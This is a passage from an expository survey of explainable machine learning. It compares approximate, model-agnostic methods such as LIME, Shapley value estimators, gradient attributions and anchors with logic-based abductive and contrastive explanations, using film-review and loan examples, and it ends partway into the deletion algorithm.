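# Scalability and precision in explanations of machine learning models

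## What it means to explain a model, and three things asked of an explanation

Explainable machine learning, also called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretable machine learning, is the study of methods for showing people why a trained model produces its outputs. Much of the work in this field produces short, approximate explanations of single predictions, with little computation and for almost any model. Other work tries to establish something exact about something limited in scope, such as one prediction or one mechanism inside a network.

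A trained model is a function f that takes an input x from a set X of possible inputs and returns an output f(x) in a set Y. For a bank, x might consist of features such as an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and f(x) might be a score that the bank compares with a cut-off. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit past cases well. No one ever writes down a reason for refusing a loan. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

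### Why reading the weights is not enough

A bank can print out every weight in its model and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused the loan. This can happen even with a linear model, the simplest case, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With five features, the applicant could check the sum by hand. With hundreds or thousands that matter, nobody can reasonably be expected to grasp why the total came out as it did. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) made this point when it introduced the explanation method LIME.

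Even a small model can be hard to explain, because what a weight means depends on which other features the model includes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a flu-risk model in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Neural networks are harder still to explain, because their inputs pass through many layers and a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated to people.

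Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently transparent. The strictest test he considers is whether a person could work through every step of the calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. A deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can do worse on that test than a compact neural network.

Lipton argues that people ask for a model's reasons, even when it is accurate, if the training objective differs from what they care about in use, because a good test score then does not show that the model meets their needs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly argue that explanations help where nobody can write out the full requirements in advance. For instance, a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. They see no need for explanations in sorting mail by postal code.

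### Kinds of explanation

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that someone makes after training and that is separate from the model. The alternative is a model that serves as its own explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe such models as designed to have explicit decision logic on a scale that people can follow. People also give post hoc explanations of their own decisions. Lipton would accept that a loan officer's stated reasons may be informative even though they reveal nothing about how the officer's brain works.

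Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, or the model's behaviour near one input. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is the reason for rejecting a particular loan application. A global explanation covers the whole model. Neither can replace the other. For example, income might be the main factor in a bank's decisions overall but play no part in its refusal of a rich applicant with three recent defaults.

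Some methods are model-agnostic, meaning they only need to submit inputs to a model and read its outputs. A bank can replace its model and keep the same explanation software, and an auditor can use the software without seeing the model's weights. Model-specific methods use the structure of one type of model, such as the branches of a decision tree, and do not work on other types.

Finally, explanations differ in form. Feature attribution gives every feature a score for its contribution to the prediction, whereas feature selection picks a small set of features that is sufficient for the prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, use an invented model of film reviews to show that the two can disagree. The model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains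 none of these.

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. Selection returns only "nice", because the rule for "nice" produced the score. Attribution by Shapley values, a method from game theory, averages what each word adds over all possible orders of adding the words. "Nice" adds 0.7 when it comes first and 0.1 when "good" is already there, so it gets 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets 0.3, even though the rule that produced the score never used it.

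The model gives a score of 0.9 to a review that calls the film "nice" and then "very good", and here selection and attribution even rank the words differently. Selection returns "very" and "good". Attribution gives "good" 0.417, "nice" 0.367 and "very" only 0.116, because "nice" would matter a lot if the other words were missing. Both answers are correct. The attribution scores summarise how the model behaves over many altered versions of the review, while the selected set concerns the review as written.

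Researchers do not use the words "explainable" and "interpretable" consistently to mark any of these divisions. Lipton found in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors still distinguish the two terms while others use them interchangeably. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals.

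Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, so an opaque model with a good explainer attached might qualify. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it by how far a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, and the same model would fail that test. It is clearer to reserve "interpretable" for models that meet this structural test and to use "explanation" for any account of what a model does. The term "mechanistic interpretability" is a customary exception, because it refers to research that explains networks by their internal parts and causal roles, and most of those networks are not interpretable in the structural sense.

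### Scalability

Scalability is how the cost of explaining grows, and at least four things drive that cost.

A larger model takes longer to answer each query, but its size otherwise has little effect on model-agnostic methods. Size affects the study of a model's internals far more, because there are more parts to examine and more interactions between them. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits, the connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour, trace the computation behind a single output token (a word or part of a word). Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to analyse.

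The number of features can be a worse problem than the size of the model. A set of n features has 2ⁿ subsets, and the Shapley formula uses all of them. Three words have only 8 subsets, but thirty features have more than a billion, so a direct calculation is impractical for many ordinary credit models.

Local methods also require a new computation for every prediction they explain. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 queries to the model. Explaining one prediction of an image-recognition network took about ten minutes. At those speeds, a million explanations made one after another would take up to five weeks for the forest and about nineteen years for the network. Newer hardware shortens both, but the total time still grows with the number of people who want an explanation.

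Mechanistic work also takes human labour. Barez and colleagues list researcher time and slow, complicated experiments among its main demands. Researchers have automated part of this work, for instance by having language models describe what a network's internal features respond to, but Barez and colleagues still consider human judgement essential.

### Precision

Precision, in the general sense, is how exact and well guaranteed an explanation's claim about the model is. It overlaps with fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. People call explanations precise in at least three senses, and a method can be precise in one sense but not the others.

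One is that a computed quantity has no error. The 0.4 for "nice" is exact in this sense because it is the Shapley value, computed without sampling or estimation. We still can't tell from it which rule produced the score.

An explanation may also be required to make a claim that holds for every input in a stated region. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a local sufficient reason as a set S of features for which fixing their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z. If no feature can be removed from S without losing this property, S is an abductive explanation.

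A claim of sufficiency also depends on the region of inputs it covers. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) requires sufficiency only within a chosen distance of the original input, while *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) also defines a global version, in which the same set of features must suffice for every input the model could receive. In the film review, "nice" suffices in Camburu and colleagues' looser sense, because the word on its own yields 0.7. It does not guarantee that score if the other words may change freely, since a review containing both "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9.

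The remaining sense is causal. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic analysis to examine the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching off a component and observing the change in output. Such an experiment can show that a component matters on the tested inputs, but it does not prove anything about untested ones. A different component may also perform the same function in parallel.

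Causes inside a model also differ from causes in the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against confusing a feature's contribution to a prediction with the effect of actually changing that feature. For example, if an applicant learns that her debts lowered her score, paying them off might not raise it, because doing so might use up her savings, which may also affect the score.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that no post hoc explanation can be precise. They reason that if an approximate second model were completely faithful to the first, nothing opaque would be left to explain, so any such explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that complete faithfulness often requires a complete description of the model. The argument is strong against a surrogate, which is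 a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, but much weaker against a single true statement about the model. For example, "These three features guarantee the refusal, whatever the rest are" is far shorter than the model and can be exactly right.

### Comprehensibility

An explanation should also be comprehensible. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can follow and use an explanation, so it depends on the reader as well as the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that a doctor at the bedside needs to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning practitioners may be able to use a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), while lay people would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. Precision can make an explanation less comprehensible.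 If it takes forty features to guarantee a refusal, the full list is true, but most applicants could do little with it.

### The usual contrast between cheap and faithful methods

Discussions of the field often reduce all this to two kinds of method. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) compares them in a table, which describes post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, which scores features by Shapley values, as correlational, approximate, easy to scale and liable to produce misleading explanations. It describes mechanistic methods as causal, closer to the model's true computation, and resource-intensive.

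This describes the best-known examples reasonably well, but it combines several separate questions. "Post hoc" refers to when an explanation is made, and most mechanistic work also examines a network after training, so Moshkovitz and colleagues count it as post hoc. The table also has no place for explanations with a logical guarantee, which are post hoc and exact, can require a great deal of computation, and identify no internal mechanism.

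The label "correlational" is also doubtful. LIME changes the input and records how the output changes, which is an experiment on the model, even though it doesn't examine the model's internals. Examining the internals doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and Sengupta and colleagues themselves warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling narratives that don't hold up under scrutiny. The single row for scalability also obscures the difference between human labour and speed, since a method can need almost no human labour and still be slow for each prediction.

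### How post hoc methods became the mainstream

Early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, but Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that even these traces fell short of what users needed. The machine learning models that replaced these systems offered no such trace. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, presented a programme to address the problem. Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), list three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, training more structured models, and "model induction", which infers an explainable model from any other model treated as a black box. The explanations were intended for end users who have to rely on the system's decisions. Work began in May 2017, with 11 teams building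 systems and another studying the psychology of explanation.

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in the same year as DARPA's presentation, and many researchers read it as creating a "right to explanation". Doshi-Velez and Kim cited the coming rules as a reason for urgency, but Lipton asked how anyone could prove that such an explanation was correct and not merely appeasing.

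Afroogh and colleagues write that DARPA pushed post hoc methods into the mainstream, at the expense of inherently interpretable models, and that the regulation made explanation a matter of compliance. They probably give DARPA too much credit. They write that its programme funded LIME, but Gunning and Aha cite LIME as existing research that helped inspire the programme's model-induction strategy. The programme's other two strategies concerned the design of the model itself.

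Convenience seems to have mattered at least as much. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% of them used feature attribution. When asked how they chose a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and 29.4% cited rigorous research backing. Only 8.8% listed complying with regulations as a goal. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more likely to respond.

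Research interests have since diverged from everyday practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% for feature attribution. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve.

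## Approximate explanations that work on any model

Many post hoc methods are based on the view that an approximate explanation is useful if its intended audience can understand it and it matches the model's behavior near the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues set out both requirements when they introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They also required the method to be model-agnostic, so that people could use it on future classifiers.

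Ribeiro and colleagues settle for explanations that are faithful to the model near one case, because they consider it "often impossible for an explanation to be completely faithful" without giving the full model. To explain the model more broadly, they select a small set of representative cases and explain each one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reason similarly. They argue that a simple model is its own best explanation but a complex one needs a simpler substitute, and they define an "explanation model" as any interpretable approximation of the original.

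Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, describe a trade-off in which the more complex the model is, the smaller the neighbourhood in which a linear explanation fits it. An explanation of a bank's score might hold for applicants whose incomes differ by thousands if the score changes smoothly, but only for near-identical applicants if it changes abruptly. Neighbourhood fidelity, a standard measure of an explanation's quality, is the average squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's output over inputs near the original.

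### LIME step by step

LIME first describes the input in terms people can understand, which may differ from the features the model uses. A text becomes a list of its words, even if the model works with vectors of numbers. An image becomes a set of superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each word or patch gets a 1 if present and a 0 if missing, so the original input is a row of ones.

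Next, LIME makes altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones, then turns them into an input the model can process, such as the text without the removed words or the image with the removed patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.

Copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME gives an altered copy z of the input x the weight

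π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text and ordinary straight-line distance for images. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of only 0.02.

LIME then looks for a simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

L measures how unfaithful g is to the model f. It is the sum of π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies, where z′ is the row of ones and zeros for copy z. Ω measures how complex g is, for example by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and set Ω to infinity for any g with more than K features, which makes K a hard limit. Because finding the best K features exactly would take too long, LIME picks K features with Lasso, a form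 of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

Each of these steps introduces approximation. The readable description may leave out what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain. The random copies differ between runs. A linear g misses interactions between features, and the limit of K drops weak features even when their combined effect is large. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling the user how well g fits the altered copies.

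The choice of σ also matters, as the first film review from the previous section shows. The invented model scores the review 0.7 as written, 0.7 if only "nice" remains, 0.6 if only "good" remains, and 0 if both words are removed. Suppose LIME may remove only those two words and gives the four resulting versions equal weight. The best linear fit then starts at 0.15, adds 0.30 for "good" and adds 0.40 for "nice". It predicts 0.85 for the review as written, which the model scores 0.7.

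If the full review instead gets a weight of 1, the versions missing one word 0.5, and the version missing both 0.1, the fit predicts 0.74 for the full review, which is closer, but "good" gets 0.12 and "nice" 0.22. As the weight on the version missing both words approaches zero, "good" falls to 0 and "nice" to 0.10, which are exactly the amounts the score would drop if that word alone were deleted from the full review. All of these fits are correct for their weights, and the model doesn't determine which weights to use.

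LIME's running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training data. For the forest of 1,000 trees, the 2016 timing works out to at most 0.6 milliseconds per copy. Explaining the image network's prediction took 10 minutes, probably because that model was much slower to run.

### Shapley values and the cost of computing them

Lundberg and Lee tried to remove the arbitrary choice of weights by first stating what the scores should satisfy. They observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one score per feature. They then asked for three properties:

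- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

Shapley values are the only scores that have all three properties. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. LIME's usual settings do not produce them. The equal-weight fit above lacks local accuracy because its total is 0.85, while the model's output is 0.7.

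For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds when the features in S are already known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, so the sum is the same average over orders as in the film review.

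The value function v gives the model's output when only some features are known. Most models cannot run with features missing, so software fills the gaps with fixed reference values or averages the output over values taken from data. The estimators below take v as given, although a different way of handling missing features can change the scores. It can also change the amount of computation, since averaging over 100 rows of data takes 100 runs of the model for each evaluation of v.

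The table shows how quickly the cost of evaluating all 2^d sets grows, at 0.6 milliseconds per evaluation, the upper limit for LIME's forest.

| Features | Sets to evaluate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.6 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 2 × 10¹⁹ years |

Special algorithms avoid this growth for some types of model, such as linear models and decision trees, but people have to estimate the explanation for an arbitrary model.

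### Sampling orders of features

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for many orders and averages the changes for each feature. Each order takes about d evaluations and gives one measurement per feature.

In the first film review, the exact values are 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice". A single random order gives either 0.6 or 0 for "good" and either 0.1 or 0.7 for "nice", so each estimate is off by 0.3. Averaging over M random orders reduces the variance of each estimate to 0.09/M and the typical error to 0.3/√M.

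| Random orders | Typical error | Chance of wrongly ranking "good" above "nice" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | less than one in a million |

Since the variance falls as 1/M with M samples, one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many samples. A small number of samples may be enough to identify a dominant feature, but ranking two features with similar scores takes far more. For a model with 100 features, sampling 1,000 feature orders would take about 100,000 model evaluations.

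Following every random order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the review, the two errors of 0.3 then cancel, so the average is exact after one pair. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that one pair always gives the exact answer if the value function has no interactions among three or more features.

The review that contains "nice" and "very good" has a three-way interaction, so one pair of opposite orders gives only approximate values. The order "very", "good", "nice" and its reverse give "good" 0.45 and "nice" 0.35, whereas the exact values are 0.417 and 0.367.

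### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, KernelSHAP, is closer to LIME. It also switches features on and off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs, but it drops the complexity penalty and gives a set S of features the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all the sets with these weights returns the Shapley values exactly. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces the fit to match the model's output at both ends.

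In the review, the fit must therefore start at 0 and end at 0.7. On their own, "good" scores 0.6 and "nice" scores 0.7, so their sum exceeds the total by 0.6. Least squares subtracts half of this excess from each score, leaving 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice".

The weights favour very small and very large sets, which give more information about single features because they show what a feature does almost alone or when almost all the others are present. With ten features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014.

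A full regression would still need all 2^d sets, so KernelSHAP samples them with probability proportional to their weights and solves the regression on that sample. Each evaluation helps estimate all d scores at once. Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

At first, KernelSHAP gave users no estimate of its error and no advice on how many samples to draw. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived a variant that is provably unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero, and showed that its variance falls as 1/M, where M is now the number of sampled sets. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census income data. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance than the variant, so they recommended keeping it and supplied error estimates and a stopping rule. They also proposed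 paired sampling, which evaluates every sampled set together with its complement, the set of all the features left out.

Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that the original KernelSHAP converges at the same rate. They tested the result on a four-player game whose exact values are easy to compute, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The spread of the estimates shrank with the square root of the sample size, so 256 times as many samples made it about 16 times smaller. Their formula predicted the spread well even at 256 samples.

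An error estimate of this kind measures only the error from sampling. A bank can learn from it that an applicant's debts scored −0.20 with a margin of error of 0.02, but both numbers apply only to the value function the bank chose.

### What newer estimators achieve

Since 2024, researchers have reduced the number of evaluations considerably, partly by choosing better sets. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) changed KernelSHAP's sampling so that every set size is equally likely, and called the result Leverage SHAP. They proved that the number of evaluations it needs for a fixed accuracy grows only as d log d for d features, whereas the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature.

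The guarantee bounds the squared error by a quantity that grows with γ, a measure of how badly a plain sum of feature scores fits the value function. A model with strong interactions between features has a large γ and needs more samples for the same accuracy. When Musco and Witter varied γ in experiments, all the regression-based estimators became less accurate as it rose.

They also compared estimators at ten evaluations per feature, on tree models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. They divided the squared error by the squared size of the true scores. On crime data with 101 features, the average result was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the widely used SHAP software library and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these averages correspond to errors of roughly 34%, 15% and 12% of the overall size of the scores. A user who runs the basic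 version with so few evaluations could easily rank the middling features incorrectly.

A better approximation of the value function can also improve the estimates. RegressionMSR, the estimator from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs and computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then uses the samples to correct for the trees' errors.

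*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) begins by explaining why paired sampling works so well. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a set is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The paper shows that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that pairing separates the two. For the first film review, "good" adds 0.3 to the odd part whether it comes first or second, so the noise in the earlier example came entirely from the even part.

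Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. It uses decision trees to find the interactions that matter most and then runs a regression on those. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with ten other estimators at roughly 100 evaluations per feature. Four of the eight tests gave these average squared errors:

| Data or model | Features | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
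|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On the crime data, OddSHAP's error is about one twentieth of permutation sampling's. Under the 1/M rule, permutation sampling would need about 230,000 evaluations to match OddSHAP's accuracy with 11,126.

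OddSHAP had the best average rank, but RegressionMSR did better on the text model, and FFD-RD had a lower error on the breast cancer data. On the text model, however, FFD-RD did worse than permutation sampling. A user with a new model can't know in advance which estimator will suit it best.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of these estimators have the same structure. Each one relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a guess at the value function, and the main part of its squared error is a variance divided by the number of samples, M. That variance depends on how the estimator picks sets and on how the guess differs from the true value function. A better guess reduces the variance, but the remaining squared error still falls only as 1/M.

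Liu and colleagues used this result to design an estimator called EASE. It uses 20% of its budget on a trial run and then samples more heavily where its guess was poor. On six real tasks with up to 200 evaluations per player, EASE had the lowest error over most of that range. Its lead was small on three tasks, where a simple guess already captured most of the value function.

All of these figures apply only when it is practical to make thousands of evaluations, which it is not when each one means retraining a model or paying for a call to a large commercial model. In *ShapleIG*, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) address this by choosing each evaluation based on the earlier ones, picking the set of players expected to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values the most. With at most 512 evaluations and between 8 and 101 players, their method matched or beat the established estimators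 in almost every comparison.

*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to language models, to find which parts of the worked examples in a prompt help a model solve mathematical problems. Each mathematical expression is a player, and each evaluation runs the model on a prompt with some expressions removed. With n expressions and at most m samples for each expression and set size, the number of runs falls from the order of 2ⁿ⁺¹ to at most 2mn². For 20 expressions and 10 samples, this is at most 8,000 runs, compared with about two million. Using whole expressions as players also keeps n small, since a prompt contains many more words than expressions.

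### Gradient methods

Neural networks allow a kind of attribution that takes much less computation. The procedure that computes derivatives during training can also compute how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input feature. One backward pass gives this slope for all the features at once, even if they are a million pixels. The method needs access to the model's internals and a function with useful slopes, so it is not model-agnostic. It doesn't work on a decision tree, for example, because the tree's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the split points.

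A slope can also miss a feature that mattered. Suppose that a credit score rises with income up to 50,000 a year and is flat after that. For an applicant who earns 100,000 the slope is zero, although the score would be much lower if she earned nothing. Integrated Gradients deals with this by following a path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. On the usual straight path, the score for feature i is

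(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

If the reference income is zero and the other features are unchanged, the score rises along the first half of the path and stays flat along the second, so income gets credit for the whole rise. The attributions for all features add up to the difference between the model's output at x and at x′.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, each of which needs a backward pass. Using more points reduces the numerical error, but the user must still choose a reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists an all-zero input, the average input and a blurred copy of the image among the common choices.

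DeepLIFT, a related method, also compares the input with a reference, but it uses fixed rules to pass contributions backwards through the network. Lundberg and Lee adapted it into Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them into scores for the whole. Combining them this way treats the network as roughly linear and the features as independent, which makes Deep SHAP faster but less accurate.

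### Learned explainers

All the sampling methods above start again with every prediction, whereas a learned explainer does most of its computation in advance. Developers train a second model on many inputs to produce attributions directly, and explaining a new prediction may then take only one run of that model. Musco and Witter mention work along these lines by Schwab and Karlen in 2019 and Jethani and colleagues in 2022, which uses information from one input to reduce the computation needed to explain another.

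Training an explainer saves computation only if it is used for enough explanations. If a bank would otherwise use 10,000 evaluations per explanation, an explainer that took 100 million evaluations to train would make up for its training after 10,000 applicants. A bank that updates its model every week might never reach that number, because each update could require retraining the explainer. The explainer is also a fitted model, and its errors may be largest for unusual applicants. With sampling, the bank can reduce the error for one applicant by running more evaluations, which a learned explainer alone does not allow.

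### Anchors

Readers can't tell from a list of scores which other cases the scores apply to. Someone who sees that low education counted against one person's predicted income doesn't know whether it would count equally against a neighbour's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, proposed anchors to make that range explicit. An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions the input being explained meets. As long as those conditions hold, the prediction will, with high probability, stay the same when the rest of the input changes. In one example, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. If a person has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts $50,000 or less, whatever their other features.

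Two numbers describe an anchor. Its coverage is the share of inputs that meet the rule's conditions. Its precision, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field, is the share of those inputs for which the model makes the same prediction. For a rule c that explains the prediction f(x),

precision = the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random input that satisfies c

The method searches for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 1 − ε, where ε is often 0.05. Short rules are easier to read and usually cover more cases. A rule that lists every feature of the applicant would have perfect precision but be nearly useless, since it would apply to hardly anyone else.

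It is impractical to compute the best rule or its precision exactly, so the algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that raises precision the most. It estimates precision by sampling. For tabular data, it takes whole rows from the dataset and overwrites the features named in the rule. It uses a statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality to determine when it has drawn enough samples to be confident that one condition is better than the others.

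By the same inequality, estimating the precision of a single fixed rule to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 samples, whether the model has ten features or ten thousand. More features do make the search for a rule longer, because there are more conditions to try at each step.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on income and hospital readmission data, using models made of 400 trees. Two rules covered 65% of the income cases and 81% of the hospital cases with high precision. They acknowledge that both models behaved simply over much of their range, which suits anchors.

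Some of the rules exposed faults in the models. When one model answered questions about a photograph, the word "What" alone was an anchor. The model answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing that word, even when asked what the ground was made of.

Precision depends on where the samples come from. For images, the algorithm keeps the patches named in the rule and fills the rest with parts of another image, which produces pictures unlike any real photograph. An anchor with a precision of 95% on such pictures can have a different precision on real photographs.

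A sampled rule can also have exceptions. In the film example, "nice" does not guarantee a score of 0.7. But if only 3% of the sampled reviews with "nice" also contain "very good", the rule has a precision of 97% and passes the usual test. A reader would learn that exceptions are rare, but not which reviews are exceptions.

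## Explanations with a logical guarantee

A rule with unknown exceptions can fit both a declined loan application and an approved one. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) considers this case and argues that such explanations are useless in practice. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her low income and short credit history. If it has approved someone else with both, they can't be the full reason, and she doesn't know what else counted against her.

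The argument for a logical guarantee is strongest where a single mistake can do serious harm. An engineer might learn that a network recognised a stop sign because of three patches of the image, and conclude that it will recognise the sign whenever those patches are visible. That conclusion is wrong if the network labels another image with the same patches as a speed limit sign. Most such explanations are right, but that helps little because the engineer can't tell which ones are wrong. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, therefore consider explanations with a formal proof more suitable for safety-critical uses.

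Marques-Silva traces this research to two teams that began independently around 2018. Researchers treat a trained model as a set of equations and prove that certain features determine its prediction. In the film example, an exact explanation of the 0.7 score would list both the word "nice" and the absence of "very good", a condition that a sampled rule can leave out.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

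An abductive explanation answers the question "Why this prediction?" with a set of features that guarantees the prediction and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) calls a set that guarantees the prediction but may contain unnecessary features a weak abductive explanation.

A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another prediction?" Let v be the original input, f the model and F the set of all features. A set S is a weak contrastive explanation if

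there is an input x such that x_(F∖S) = v_(F∖S) and f(x) ≠ f(v)

A set of features S is a weak contrastive explanation if changing only the features in S can change the prediction. It is a contrastive explanation if it also loses this property when any feature is removed. For a model that returns a number, Marques-Silva counts the prediction as unchanged if |f(x) − f(v)| ≤ δ, where v is the original input, x is the changed input, and δ is the largest change the user wants to ignore.

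As an example, take a bank whose model uses four yes/no features: recent default, low income, high debts and short credit history. It refuses anyone with a recent default, and anyone with both low income and high debts. For an applicant with all four problems, the explanations are:

| Kind | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Abductive | {default}; {low income, high debts} |
| Contrastive | {default, low income}; {default, high debts} |

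The explanations don't include the short credit history, because the model doesn't use it. To get a loan, this applicant would need a clean record and either a higher income or lower debts.

Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation, as in the table. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and vice versa.

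By definition, a set of features S fails to guarantee the prediction exactly when changing features outside S can alter it, which means that some contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S. So S guarantees the prediction exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. The same reasoning works with the two kinds of explanation swapped. Someone who has the full list of one kind can therefore work out the other without using the model again, although the list may be very long.

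### The deletion algorithm

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) find an abductive explanation by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time. At each step they let one feature vary and use a solver to search for a counterexample, an input that matches the remaining fixed features but gets a different prediction. If there is none, the feature is unnecessary and they drop it; otherwise they keep it.

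For the loan applicant, the steps are:

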